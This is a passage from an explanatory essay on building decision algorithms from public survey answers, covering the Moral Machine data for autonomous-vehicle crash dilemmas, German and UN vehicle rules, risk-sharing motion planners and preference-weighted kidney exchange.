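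If neither technical means nor the law determined what to do, the car would score each outcome with the mean of all 1.3 million weight vectors and choose the one with the highest score.

The 23 features don't include whether the car has to swerve, although Moral Machine varied this and its visitors slightly preferred the car to stay on course. The prototype therefore can't account for a person's view that it is worse to steer into someone than to fail to steer away from them.

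Small weights can also have large effects. Suppose the car must kill either a man inside it or a man on a crossing with no signal, and the outcomes are otherwise identical. The weight on being a passenger or a pedestrian then decides who dies, however small it is. In the manuscript version of their paper, Awad and colleagues wrote that the preferences for sparing pedestrians and for staying on course seemed too weak to be fully relevant to policy debates. The prototype has no threshold below which it ignores a preference and, for instance, chooses at random.

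### What the tests measured

Noothigattu and colleagues tested separately how well they could fit individual models and how well they could average them, starting with simulated voters. In the table, the two middle columns show how often the fitted weights gave the same Borda winner as the true weights. The last column shows how often the averaged model agreed with a Borda count over all the voters.

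| Simulated setting | Fitted to 30 answers per voter | Fitted to 100 answers per voter | Averaged model, many voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 features, 5 alternatives | 84.3% | 92.4% | 93.9% |
| The same, with 40 voters in the fitting test instead of 20 | 89.3% | 94.9% | – |
| 10 features, 3 alternatives | 88.8% | 93.5% | 96.2% |
| 20 features, 5 alternatives | 74.6% | 88.2% | 94.7% |

Guessing among five alternatives would be right 20 per cent of the time, so even the lowest figure is far better than chance. Doubling the number of voters helped because random errors in their models partly cancelled out.

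Noothigattu and colleagues could not repeat the fitting test on the Moral Machine data, because nobody knows which outcome would win a vote among the actual 1.3 million people. They could only test the averaging. Running every person's model would have taken too long, so they repeatedly picked a person at random and drew a ranking from that person's fitted model. They then applied the Borda count to these rankings and compared the winner with the averaged model's choice. Across 3,000 test cases, the two agreed 98.2 per cent of the time with two alternatives and 95.1 per cent with ten.

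These figures are good evidence that averaging the fitted models loses little information compared with letting them all vote, but they aren't evidence that the models are right, because both sides of the comparison use the same models. If a programming error had reversed the sign of every weight, the averaged model and the vote would both choose to save the cat instead of the child, and they would still agree in about 98.2 per cent of two-way choices.

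The researchers could have run a more informative test by fitting each model to some of a person's answers and checking whether it predicted the rest. This would have compared the models with choices people actually made, though not with what they would decide together or after more thought.

### Too few answers per person

The 1.3 million people gave about 14 answers each, less than half the smallest number in the table. The prototype also has more features than any of the simulations. Noothigattu and colleagues say that 14 answers may not be enough for truly accurate individual models, and they point to later work that reduces the problem by sharing information between people's models.

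The prototype fits each person's model separately. If the errors in these models are random, the average of over a million of them can still be accurate. But 14 answers are usually too few to determine a person's 22 weights, one for each independent feature (the total number of characters is the sum of the other counts, so it isn't independent). Some weight vector will normally reproduce all 14 answers, and then, as with a driver who always picks the nearer charity, no finite weights are the best fit. The paper uses plain maximum likelihood, which has no safeguard against this, so the length of the vector that the computer returns depends on when it stops searching. Longer vectors have more influence on the mean, so a technical setting could affect how much each person counts.

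In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) used answers from the same website to develop the remedy that Noothigattu and colleagues point to. They first described the characters by more general features, such as being female, old or a doctor. An answer about a female doctor then gives some information about women and about doctors, and the computer has 18 weights to estimate instead of 24.

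Next, they assumed that the weight vectors of people in a group, such as a country, follow a bell-shaped distribution around a shared average. In this *hierarchical* model, the computer estimates the average, the spread and each person's weights together. The model makes extreme weights improbable, so a person who gave only a few consistent answers no longer gets an enormous weight vector. The computer also estimates which weights are correlated. If people who care strongly about babies usually care about pregnant women too, an answer about a baby improves the estimate for both.

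Kim and colleagues did test their model on answers it had not seen. They took 10,000 visitors who had completed a session and drew samples of between 4 and 128 people. The computer learned from each person's first eight answers and predicted the remaining five. The researchers compared four models:

- one set of weights on the characters, shared by everyone
- one set of weights on the general features, shared by everyone
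- a separate set of weights for each person, with no information from anyone else
- the hierarchical model.

The hierarchical model predicted best, and its accuracy rose as the sample grew. The two shared models also improved, but they couldn't represent differences between people. The separate models didn't improve, because each used only one person's answers. Kim and colleagues plot the accuracies as curves without stating percentages, so the results are hard to compare precisely with those of other systems.

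The model could also identify difficult dilemmas. The 1,727 visitors from the United States generally took longer to answer when the model's predicted probability of swerving was near 50 per cent. The model was trained only on their choices, so their response times provide some independent support for it as a description of how people decide.

Pooling makes people with unusual views look more typical than they are. If someone has given only eight answers, the model relies heavily on the rest of her group's answers and pulls her weights towards the group average. This should matter little if the computer averages everyone anyway, but it would matter more in a vote among individual models, because the models would agree more than the people do.

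Kim and colleagues left the final step, combining people's weights, to others. They wrote that Noothigattu and colleagues' method "ensures global utility maximization", which is more than its inventors claimed. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* points out that Noothigattu and colleagues never directly equate a credible decision with an ethical one.

### Later work on the same answers

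To deal with the shortage of answers, *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) screens out bots and keeps only people who gave between 100 and 500 answers, which should allow much better individual models. But visitors in the data of Awad and colleagues gave only about 17 answers each on average, so at most about one in six can have given 100, and the true share is probably much smaller. Giving 100 answers takes nearly eight sessions of a game about fatal crashes, and people who play that much may not be typical even of the website's visitors.

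*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) instead pools the answers within each country. Like Kim and colleagues, it uses moral features, but it fits a single vector of 24 weights per country, which gives 137 voters. Each model is based on at least 1,000 complete scenarios. However, the models don't capture disagreement within a country, and a small country counts as much as a large one.

The vehicle prototype gives every visitor equal weight, so a country's influence depends on how many of its people happened to find the site. Awad and colleagues considered this and other options for their own worldwide results, including weighting countries by population, and concluded that each could be defended and criticised. Choosing among them is a decision about whose preferences count, which the data can't determine.

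The weighted sum may also be too simple for these dilemmas. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019) started with a basic choice model of the Moral Machine answers and added features until the model predicted them about as well as a neural network. This suggests that the basic model missed real patterns in people's choices, and the prototype's 23 features may miss some of them too.

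*ConjointNet* (2025) reanalysed about 15.2 million records of dilemmas between two groups of pedestrians, using a model that combines a weighted sum with a more flexible part. It cautions that the standard method for estimating such preferences requires fully randomised dilemmas, and the website's were not fully randomised. Awad and colleagues had tried to correct for this by weighting some types of dilemma more heavily.

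More recently, researchers have compared language models with the human results. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) gave language models 10,000 newly generated dilemmas, estimated the same nine preferences from their answers and measured how far these were from the human averages. A small distance means that a model chooses much as the website's visitors did on average. It can't show whether a more representative group of people would have chosen the same way, because the human averages still come from the original visitors.

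## Do any autonomous vehicles decide this way, and should they?

There is no public evidence that any company lets a survey or a vote decide whom its vehicles spare. Outsiders can't rule it out completely, because companies disclose only part of how their vehicles make decisions. What they disclose is mostly about predicting other road users and avoiding a crash. In Germany, a car that used all 23 features of the vehicle prototype to decide whom to spare would break the law.

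### What vehicles on the road do

Waymo runs driverless taxis in the United States and says its vehicles had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver by March 2026. The company published a description of its software in December 2025, after several deadly incidents involving pets. *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) reports that the system combines faster and slower forms of AI to predict what other road users will do.

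Waymo also tests its vehicles in scenarios where another road user creates a conflict and the vehicle needs an urgent evasive manoeuvre, as described in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2026). This testing is difficult because the number of possible scenarios is practically endless. A good result would show that the vehicle avoids crashes well, but not whom it would hit if it couldn't avoid everyone.

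On 23 January 2026, a Waymo vehicle hit a young pedestrian in Santa Monica, California. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the company contacted the national road safety regulator the same day, and that the regulator intended to investigate. Koopman, in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, adds that the crash happened near a school and that the child's injury was minor. He objects to companies calling such crashes physically unavoidable, because a careful driver would have responded to the risks beforehand, for instance by slowing down where children might run into the road. The Moral Machine dilemmas leave out the driving that led up to the emergency, so visitors can't say that the car should have been going more slowly.

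Regulators have also concentrated on safe driving in general. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. Manufacturers must show in a *safety case* that the system poses no unreasonable risk (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). According to UN News (2026), the system must also drive at least as well as a competent human, and manufacturers must monitor their vehicles on the road and equip them to record safety data.

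None of these requirements ranks possible victims. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary, mentions a ban on systems that modify themselves by learning in real time. The vehicle prototype would probably comply, since its weights stay fixed once the computer has averaged them. According to the summary, Canada must put the framework into its own law before anyone can enforce it there.

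### What German law rules out

Germany has rules about the dilemmas themselves. In 2016 its transport minister appointed an ethics commission, chaired by a former constitutional judge, with members from philosophy, law, the car industry, consumer organisations and the Catholic Church. The commission based its 20 rules on discussion and expert hearings rather than a survey. Under its report, *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), manufacturers should first try to prevent dilemmas through better sensors and brakes, defensive driving and limits on where the vehicles operate. If harm is unavoidable, the car must put human life before animals and property, and must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution.

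The commission found it harder to decide whether a car may consider the number of victims. It accepted that general programming to reduce injuries may be justifiable, because nobody knows before an accident who will be involved, and a program that lowers everyone's risk equally is in the interest even of those it later harms. The commission compared this to vaccination, which protects people in general but injures a few who can't be identified in advance. But it refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several others. Its members could not agree on what a car should do when several people are already in immediate danger and the only question is how many it can save.

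The commission also doubted that anyone could write a satisfactory program for choosing between lives. After an emergency, a court can decide that a human driver acted unlawfully but was not to blame. The commission thought that such judgements depend too much on the particular situation to be written as rules in advance. This is a serious objection to any preference model, which has to apply past answers to new situations. However, leaving the question open doesn't prevent harm, because the car will still do something, even if it only brakes in a straight line.

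Parliament turned part of this into law with the Autonomous Driving Act, which came into force on 28 July 2021, according to the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2021). The government's bill, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), requires an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority and, where it can't avoid endangering one person or another, does not weight them by personal features. The bill bases this on the constitution's guarantee of human dignity and the right to life. According to the bill, a general rule is more suitable because detailed rules for each dilemma would always leave gaps. A human supervisor outside the car can approve some unusual manoeuvres, such as driving around a crashed vehicle on the wrong side of the road, but the car must handle sudden events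 by itself.

The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), an ordinance last amended in May 2026, describes what the car must do to avoid a collision:

1. It detects the people, animals and objects around it.
2. It predicts how they will move, assuming that other vehicles can slow by at most ten metres per second every second, and weighs the risks to everything the law protects.
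3. It brakes, swerves or makes another suitable manoeuvre, following the result and the statute's priorities.

The ordinance thus requires the car to weigh risks, but the priorities come from the statute, not from a survey. Manufacturers must also give the licensing authority access to their software and algorithms if it needs them to monitor vehicles on the market, so in principle the authority could discover a hidden weight on age.

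In 2020, 14 experts appointed by the European Commission published *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*. They endorsed the German commission's work as a source of important general principles, including the ban on using age and gender. Their 20 recommendations do not bind manufacturers.

The table applies the German rules to the features that Moral Machine varied.

| Feature | Could a car in Germany use it? |
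|---|---|
| Age, gender, fitness | No |
| Social status | No, if it counts as a personal feature, though the official examples don't include it |
| Humans or pets | Yes, and the car must put humans first |
| Number of people | Perhaps, as part of a general program to reduce injuries |
| Passengers or pedestrians | Unclear, but the commission held that people who create a traffic risk must not sacrifice uninvolved people |
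| Crossing legally or illegally | Neither the commission's rules nor the statute settles this directly |
| Staying on course or swerving | No direct rule, though swerving into someone to save others may count as sacrificing that person |

The prototype would have to replace its 18 separate counts of human characters with a single count of people, and the strong preference for the young would disappear. Moral Machine visitors spared the dog more often than the criminal, but a German car would have to spare the criminal over the dog.

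Noothigattu and colleagues wanted a vote only in cases the law doesn't cover, so their method could still help decide, for example, whether to favour pedestrians who cross legally. But they built the prototype to decide much more than that.

### When people can choose equal treatment

Many people seem to agree with the German ban when a survey gives them that option. Moral Machine doesn't let people answer that a person's gender or age should make no difference. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested what happens when people can choose this answer.

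Their first study had 2,352 participants from the United States and the United Kingdom, in samples designed to resemble each country's population. The researchers randomly assigned 1,129 of them to choose which of two groups a car should save, one feature at a time. The results closely matched those of Moral Machine, and 87.7 per cent chose to save women over men. The other 1,223 could also choose to treat both groups equally, and 97.9 per cent of them did so for men and women.

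The third option in this study did not mention killing, which may have made it more attractive. In a second study, with 843 Americans, Bigman and Gray reworded it to say that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature. Most participants still chose it for gender (92.6 per cent), fitness (88.8 per cent) and social status (84.7 per cent). Obeying the law was the exception, as 53.1 per cent wanted the car to spare people who did over people who didn't.

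In a third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One car's decisions depended only on the structure of the situation, such as how many people it could save and whether it would have to swerve. The other's also depended on personal features such as age, gender and status. Most of them (89.9 per cent) chose the first car.

Bigman and Gray also imagine a version of Moral Machine that makes people choose between Black and white victims. The combined answers might reveal a racial bias, but this would not mean people want cars to act on it.

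The Moral Machine researchers, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, answered in the same journal with *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*. They argue that their dilemmas make several priorities compete, which shows how much each one matters relative to the others. Visitors who thought age should not count could ignore it when they chose, and if millions had done this, the results would have shown no preference about age. The researchers accept, though, that nobody could state such a view directly.

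They also object that the wording of the third option, "treat equally", sounds attractive, when the same policy could be described as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. The less flattering wording in the second study reduced support for equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

Awad and colleagues then report previously unpublished data. After 13 dilemmas, visitors could open a page with nine sliders, one for each preference. The age slider, for instance, ran from saving the young to saving the old, with equal treatment in the middle. Each slider started roughly where the visitor's answers suggested. The results cover 585,531 people who moved at least one slider.

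On the sliders, visitors again showed strong preferences for sparing humans, more lives, the young and pedestrians who cross legally. The most common position was the middle for gender, fitness, passengers versus pedestrians, and staying on course versus swerving. It was also the middle for social status, although the same visitors had favoured people of higher status in the dilemmas. The researchers suggest that the dilemmas picked up an implicit bias that people would not want a car to act on.

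This evidence has weaknesses too. The visitors had chosen to take part, had just answered 13 forced choices, and may have left sliders near their starting positions. The pattern was similar when the researchers counted only the sliders that people had moved, but that only partly addresses the last problem, because sliders moved slightly were also counted.

The two groups of researchers disagree less than their exchange suggests. In both groups' data, people who could ask for equal treatment tended to do so for gender, fitness and status. The results differ mainly on age. About 80 per cent of participants in Bigman and Gray's first study wanted the car to treat children and elderly people equally, while the most common slider position in the other group's data favoured the young.

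In a later paper, Paulo and Bigman point out that equal treatment is ambiguous and propose asking about impartiality instead. Suppose a car can save either one person or five. It could toss a coin, which gives everyone the same chance of being saved, or it could count each life equally and save the five. Someone who wants the car to treat people equally might mean either.

The prototype could be improved by offering respondents a third answer, or by first asking them which features should count at all, as the kidney researchers did. Either change would make a car less likely to act on a preference that most respondents would reject if asked about it directly.

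### Certain deaths and everyday risks

Visitors to Moral Machine know exactly who will die, but a real car has to estimate who is nearby, how they will move and how badly a collision would hurt them. The Ethics Commission noted in 2017 that vehicles did not yet have the information needed to forecast an accident's effects reliably.

Suppose that staying in lane gives an elderly pedestrian a 1 per cent chance of dying, while swerving gives a child a 0.5 per cent chance. Someone who would save the child if both deaths were certain might still want the car to swerve, because this halves the risk of a death. Another person might want it to stay in lane, because they think protecting the child justifies the higher risk. Neither the original survey nor the weights fitted to their answers can distinguish between these two people.

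Researchers could add probabilities to the dilemmas. This would answer the objection in principle, but each person would have more to judge, and the prototype already has too few answers per person.

*Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* argues that such dilemmas are rare and are not the most urgent ethical question about vehicle safety. Ordinary driving also divides risk between people. A car that gives a cyclist more room may have to move closer to oncoming traffic, and a car that waits behind the cyclist delays its passengers. Each choice carries only a tiny risk, but a fleet of cars makes such choices constantly.

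Awad and colleagues, the Moral Machine researchers, reply that some deaths could offend the public so deeply that they derail the whole industry, so it is important to know how people would react even to rare cases. This is a good reason to study public opinion about dilemmas, but a weaker reason to program cars to follow the results, because a company or regulator can take the public's reaction into account without following a vote.

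### Citizens and customers

People's answers also depend on whether a survey asks what cars in general should do or what their own car should do. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) surveyed Americans online about cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save a larger number of others. Participants approved of such cars and wanted other people to buy them, but would rather ride in a car that protects its passengers. They also disliked the government requiring cars to make this sacrifice, and were less willing to buy an autonomous car if it did.

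A manufacturer that asks its customers may therefore end up with a car that puts passengers' safety ahead of pedestrians'. A regulator could instead ask citizens what would be best overall, but it may get a rule that many of them would avoid by keeping their old cars. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that keeping old cars in use could lead to more deaths if it delays a technology that would prevent many more accidents than the rule affects.

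An aggregation rule can combine either set of answers, but it can't determine which to use. One good argument for asking people as citizens is that pedestrians and cyclists bear the risk without buying the car. A common rule would also stop manufacturers from competing to protect their own customers by putting everyone else at greater risk. But the people surveyed did not want the government to impose such a rule, and a regulator can't simply ignore that part of their answers.

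These purchases were hypothetical, and people might behave differently when buying a real car. They might also care less about the issue when taking a short ride in a driverless taxi than when choosing a family car.

### Sharing risk by stated principles

Designers can apply ethical principles to the small risks of ordinary traffic instead of learning a rule from survey answers. In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) built this approach into a motion planner, the software that repeatedly chooses the car's path over the next few seconds.

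For each of many possible paths, the planner estimates every road user's risk, which is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. It then compares the paths using several principles: reduce the total risk, protect the person who is worst off, share risk equally, and consider who is responsible for the danger. It also has a maximum acceptable risk.

An invented example shows how these principles can conflict. A car can either pass a cyclist closely or move out towards an oncoming vehicle. The numbers are each person's risk in arbitrary units.

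| Path | Passenger | Cyclist | Oncoming driver | Total | Highest individual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass closely | 1 | 9 | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Pass widely | 3 | 4 | 4 | 11 | 4 |

Passing closely has the lower total risk, but passing widely is better for the worst-off person and spreads the risk more evenly. If the oncoming driver were speeding, the principle of responsibility might give that driver's risk less weight, which would strengthen the case for passing widely. None of these comparisons uses age, gender or social status.

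*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) continues this line of work with a planner that can switch between the perspectives of different road users. In its example of a car passing a cyclist, passing closely would be safest for the passenger, but leaving more room would be safest for the cyclist. According to the paper, ethical driving is harder to define and measure than safety or travel time.

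This approach makes the moral assumptions easier to inspect than a list of 23 averaged weights. It still needs weights, because someone has to decide how much extra total risk is worth accepting to protect the cyclist. Geisslinger and colleagues derive their principles from ethical theory and European recommendations, but people who accept all the principles could still disagree about how to balance them.

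A survey of public preferences could be useful here. It could show people an ordinary street and ask how much room the car should leave the cyclist, given the added risk to its passenger and the oncoming driver. Respondents would judge risks they actually face, often from more than one side, since many people both drive and cycle. They might still answer differently as citizens than as customers, so a regulator would have to decide which question to ask them.

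## How was a kidney exchange algorithm fitted to survey answers?

Freedman and colleagues used survey answers more narrowly than the vehicle prototype did. Their algorithm first finds the largest number of transplants possible, and it uses people's preferences only to choose between sets of transplants that tie for that number. The method began in Freedman's undergraduate thesis at Duke University, *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Incorporate Human Values* (2017). The group published the method in 2018 and revised it in 2020.

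### Pairs, cycles and chains

Barkel, Colley and colleagues (2025) report in *Operational research approaches and mathematical models for kidney exchange* that around 40 per cent of living donors are medically incompatible with the person they want to help. Surgeons in South Korea carried out the first kidney exchanges in 1991, and the Netherlands set up the first national programme in 2004.

Researchers describe an exchange as a *graph*, a set of points joined by arrows. Each point is a patient paired with her donor, and an arrow from pair X to pair Y means X's donor could give a kidney to Y's patient. Blood type rules out many arrows. Type O donors can give to anyone, but type O patients can receive only from type O donors. Type AB patients can receive from anyone, but type AB donors can give only to type AB patients.

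A *cycle* is a closed loop of arrows in which every donor gives a kidney and every patient gets one. Surgeons perform all the operations in a cycle at the same time, so that no donor can back out after his own patient has received a kidney. This takes many surgical teams, and one illness or failed test can stop the whole cycle, so exchanges usually limit cycles to two, three or four pairs.

A *chain* starts with a donor who isn't paired with a patient and is willing to give a kidney to anyone. The donor paired with the patient who receives it then gives to the next patient, and so on. Every patient in a chain can receive a kidney before her own donor gives one, so the operations needn't happen at the same time and chains can be longer. One early chain consisted of ten transplants over eight months.

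### Finding the largest set of transplants

No donor can give twice, so a pair can take part in only one cycle or chain. To find the largest set of transplants, the computer gives each permitted cycle or chain a variable that equals 1 if the cycle or chain goes ahead and 0 if it doesn't. It then maximises the total number of transplants while ensuring that, for each pair, the variables of all the cycles and chains that include the pair add up to no more than 1. This is an *integer program*, an optimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers.

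Take the earlier example of three pairs, in which the type A patient, here in pair 2, can swap with pair 1 or pair 3 but not with both. If x stands for the swap between pairs 1 and 2, and y for the swap between pairs 2 and 3, the program is

maximise 2x + 2y, subject to x + y ≤ 1

because pair 2 belongs to both swaps. Either swap gives a total of 2. The software returns only one of them, and technical details of the software determine which. Chang, Khare and Shmoys (2026), in *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange*, describe this as leaving patients to the "whims of solvers". Barkel and colleagues report research showing that a solver doesn't return all the best solutions equally often. Yet very few papers discuss how to choose among them fairly, according to *Fair integer programming under dichotomous and cardinal preferences* (2023).

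Not every pool produces a tie. Freedman and colleagues also describe one with four pairs, here called P, Q, R and S:

| Pair | Patient's blood type | Donor's blood type |
|---|---|---|
| P | AB | O |
| Q | O | AB |
| R | O | A |
| S | A | AB |

P can swap with Q, which gives two transplants. Or P's donor can give to R's patient, R's donor to S's patient and S's donor to P's patient, which gives three. The prototype always chooses the cycle of three, whoever Q's patient is.

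### Choosing the features

The researchers recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In the first survey, 100 people each named four patient features that a kidney policy morally ought to take into account and four that it ought not to. Two researchers independently sorted the answers into categories. They dropped features that exchanges already use, such as medical compatibility.

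| Category | Ought to count | Ought not to count |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 80 | 10 |
| Health behaviour, such as diet and drug use | 53 | 5 |
| Other health problems | 44 | 9 |
| Dependents | 18 | 5 |
| Criminal record | 9 | 4 |
| Expected future | 8 | 1 |
| Contribution to society | 7 | 3 |
| Attitude | 6 | 0 |

The instructions gave age as an example of a feature, which probably raised its count. People answering an open question also tend to name whatever comes to mind first. The researchers note that 30 people might have said yes if asked directly about criminal records, though few thought of them unprompted. They used the top three categories because support fell sharply after the third.

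### Eight patients and 8,092 answers

The researchers then gave each of the three features two possible values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old. Before her diagnosis, she had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day. She had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. This makes eight possible patients and 28 possible pairs of patients.

Another 289 people judged all 28 pairs in random order, imagining each time that they had a single kidney to give. Half saw the two patients in swapped positions on the screen, in case position affected their answers. Participants took seven minutes on average, or about 15 seconds a question, and the fastest took a minute and a half.

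In the table, "chosen" is how often people picked a patient when that patient was one of the two options. The score comes from the Bradley-Terry model, fitted to everyone's pooled answers.

| Age | Drinking | Skin cancer | Chosen | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | rare | no | 94.0% | 1.000 |
| 30 | rare | in remission | 76.8% | 0.236 |
| 30 | heavy | no | 63.2% | 0.103 |
| 70 | rare | no | 56.1% | 0.070 |
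| 30 | heavy | in remission | 43.5% | 0.036 |
| 70 | rare | in remission | 36.3% | 0.024 |
| 70 | heavy | no | 23.6% | 0.011 |
| 70 | heavy | in remission | 6.4% | 0.003 |

Age mattered most. On average, people chose the four younger patients 69 per cent of the time and the four older ones 31 per cent. The split was 66 to 34 between rare and heavy drinkers, and 59 to 41 between patients without and with cancer. But heavy drinking and cancer together outweighed age, since the 70-year-old with neither problem was chosen more often than the 30-year-old with both.

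Participants may have cared more about drinking than cancer because they held heavy drinkers partly responsible for their illness. They may also have worried that a heavy drinker would damage the new kidney. Either reason would lead to the same survey answers, but only the second is about how much good the transplant would do. The researchers caution that other habits and illnesses might produce a different result.

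When they fitted the model to the features instead of to eight separate patients, it multiplied a patient's score by about 0.09 for being 70, 0.13 for heavy drinking and 0.29 for cancer. This gives the same ranking. (The published table appears to list these scores in order of profile number, beside the wrong patients. Read in that order, the score for heavy drinking times the score for cancer equals the score for a patient with both.)

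### Using the scores only to break ties

The algorithm solves the integer program twice. The first time, it counts every transplant as 1 and finds the largest possible number of transplants, Q. The second time, it maximises the sum of the recipients' scores while requiring at least Q transplants.

In the three-pair example, if pair 1's patient is 30 and pair 3's is 70, and both drink little and have no cancer, their scores are 1.000 and 0.070. Pair 2's patient gets a kidney whichever swap goes ahead, so her score adds the same amount to both totals. The algorithm therefore chooses the swap with pair 1.

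In the four-pair example, if Q's patient has the highest score and the patients of R and S both have the lowest, Q's score is 1.000 and the other two add up to about 0.006. Without the extra rule, the algorithm would therefore treat one patient instead of two. The survey never asked anyone to choose between different numbers of patients, so Freedman and colleagues thought it would be wrong to use the scores to make that choice.

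### What changed in the simulations

The researchers tested the algorithm on a simulated exchange. Every day some pairs joined the pool, others left, and the algorithm matched as many of the rest as it could. The researchers gave each match a 50 per cent chance of going ahead, because late medical problems and surgeons' refusals stop many real transplants. Barkel and colleagues report that about 69 per cent of selected transplants in the United Kingdom went ahead between 2019 and 2023. The researchers modelled the pool on a national exchange in the United States where they could, and otherwise on the country's general population. They ran 20 simulations of five years each, both with the scores and with a standard algorithm that ignored them.

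Both algorithms matched about 62 per cent of all pairs. The rates could have differed, because matching one patient instead of another today changes which matches are possible later. The standard algorithm matched patients of every profile at about the same rate, while the one that used the scores matched patients with the top profile nearly twice as often as those with the bottom one. Breaking ties can have a large effect because a patient who stays in the pool can lose one tie after another.

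The researchers then looked separately at pairs that are hard to match because the patient has type O blood, the donor has type AB blood, or both. Among these pairs, the scores substantially raised the preferred patients' chances of being matched and lowered those of the others. All other pairs did about equally well under both algorithms, probably because an easily matched patient who loses a tie soon gets another opportunity, while a type O patient may not.

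The same judgement about drinking can therefore disadvantage a type O patient much more than a type AB patient. Survey participants knew nothing about the fictional patients' blood types, so they can't have meant to put the burden on people who were already hard to match. Freedman and colleagues expect the pattern to hold in real exchanges and with other priorities, but take no position on whether it is a reason for or against setting priorities this way.

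In a third set of simulations, the researchers tested whether the size of the scores mattered. They kept the ranking but spaced the scores evenly, from 1.000 for the top profile to 0.993 for the bottom one, and the results hardly changed.

The size of the gaps between scores can in principle affect which patients are treated. One solution might treat a patient with the top profile and one with the bottom profile, while an equally large solution treats two with the second profile. The mixed pair has the higher total under the original scores, 1.003 to 0.472, but the lower total under the evenly spaced scores, 1.993 to 1.998. Such cases must have been rare in the simulations or had little effect overall.

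### What a score can't measure

Noothigattu and colleagues objected that if people choose one patient over another nine times in ten, that doesn't make her transplant worth nine times as much. If everyone thought two patients had almost equal claims but slightly preferred the younger one, they would all choose her, and the model would put the two patients' scores as far apart as it could. Freedman and colleagues make the same point about their own results. The top score is more than four times the next one, but they don't conclude that saving the top patient is more than four times as important.

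This objection matters much less when the algorithm uses the scores only to break ties. No score can outweigh an additional transplant, and the simulations suggest that only the order of the scores matters much. The method still assumes that patients whom people choose more often should come first, but this assumption is weaker and much easier to defend than the assumption that the scores measure value.

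But the ranking treats a narrow majority the same as near-unanimity. According to the scores, about 60 people in 100 would choose the 30-year-old heavy drinker over the 70-year-old who rarely drank, when neither has cancer. The algorithm would choose the 30-year-old in every direct tie between them. Like Moral Machine, the kidney survey gave people no way to say that two patients had equal claims, so some of the 60 may have had only a slight preference, or none.

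### Questions about a waiting list

Participants in both surveys read about the kidney waiting list, not about an exchange, and this could affect their answers. Patients on the waiting list hope for a kidney from a stranger who has died, while every patient in an exchange brings a donor whose kidney will help somebody else. Someone could reasonably favour the young on the waiting list but think that patients who each bring a donor should have equal chances.

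The researchers could test this by describing an exchange to another group and then asking the same 28 questions. Without such a test, nobody knows whether the ranking would be different. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) repeated kidney dilemmas over two weeks and found that even the same question doesn't always get the same answer.

Freedman and colleagues mention other obstacles to using their scores in a real exchange. The scores would have to cover more than two patient ages, and the people who set the priorities should be able to ask an expert about, for example, the outlook for a patient with skin cancer in remission.

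### Sampling from people's disagreements

In *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, Freedman (2020) used the same 289 people's answers to build an algorithm that doesn't always favour the same profiles. It uses the *Berry-Levinsohn-Pakes model*, which economists developed to estimate how consumers with different tastes choose among products such as cars. Here the patients take the place of the products.

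In the model, each person puts her own weights on a patient being 30, drinking rarely and not having cancer. As in Kim and colleagues' model of the Moral Machine answers, these weights follow a bell-shaped distribution across the population. Because the computer fits this distribution to each person's 28 answers as a set, it can distinguish a population in which some people consistently favour the young and others consistently don't from one in which everybody wavers.

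When a pair joins the simulated exchange, the computer randomly draws a set of weights from this distribution for that pair. It uses these weights, which are unrelated to the donor's own opinions, to score every patient who could receive the donor's kidney. The algorithm still maximises the number of transplants first and then the total score, but less popular patients now win some of the ties.

Freedman compared this algorithm with the single-score version and with one that weighted all patients equally, running 50 five-year simulations of each. Freedman measured success by how the recipient's profile ranked, from 1 (best) to 8 (worst), under the weights assigned to the donor's pair. The median average rank was 3.24 with sampled weights, 3.66 with a single score and 4.06 with equal weights. All three algorithms matched about 62 per cent of patients.

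These ranks are weak evidence that sampling satisfies people better. The sampling algorithm has a built-in advantage because it chooses matches using the same weights that are then used to rank them. A better test would use respondents' own rankings, ideally from people whose answers weren't used to fit the algorithm. The match rates for each profile are more informative. The single-score algorithm almost always matched patients with the top profile, while the sampling algorithm's rates fell between that pattern and equal treatment.

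Sampling can also settle a tie for a reason unrelated to the competing patients. In the three-pair example, suppose pair 2's weights give pair 1's patient a score of 0.9 and pair 3's patient 0.6. Pair 2's patient would receive her kidney from pair 1's donor or pair 3's donor, and those pairs' weights might give her scores of 0.3 and 0.8. The swap with pair 1 then totals 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2, and the swap with pair 3 totals 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. Pair 3's patient wins, even though the only weights that compare the two competing patients give pair 1's patient the higher score. Two random scores for pair 2's patient, who would get a kidney either way, decided the outcome. With a single score for each patient, she would add the same amount to both totals.

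### Drawing lots

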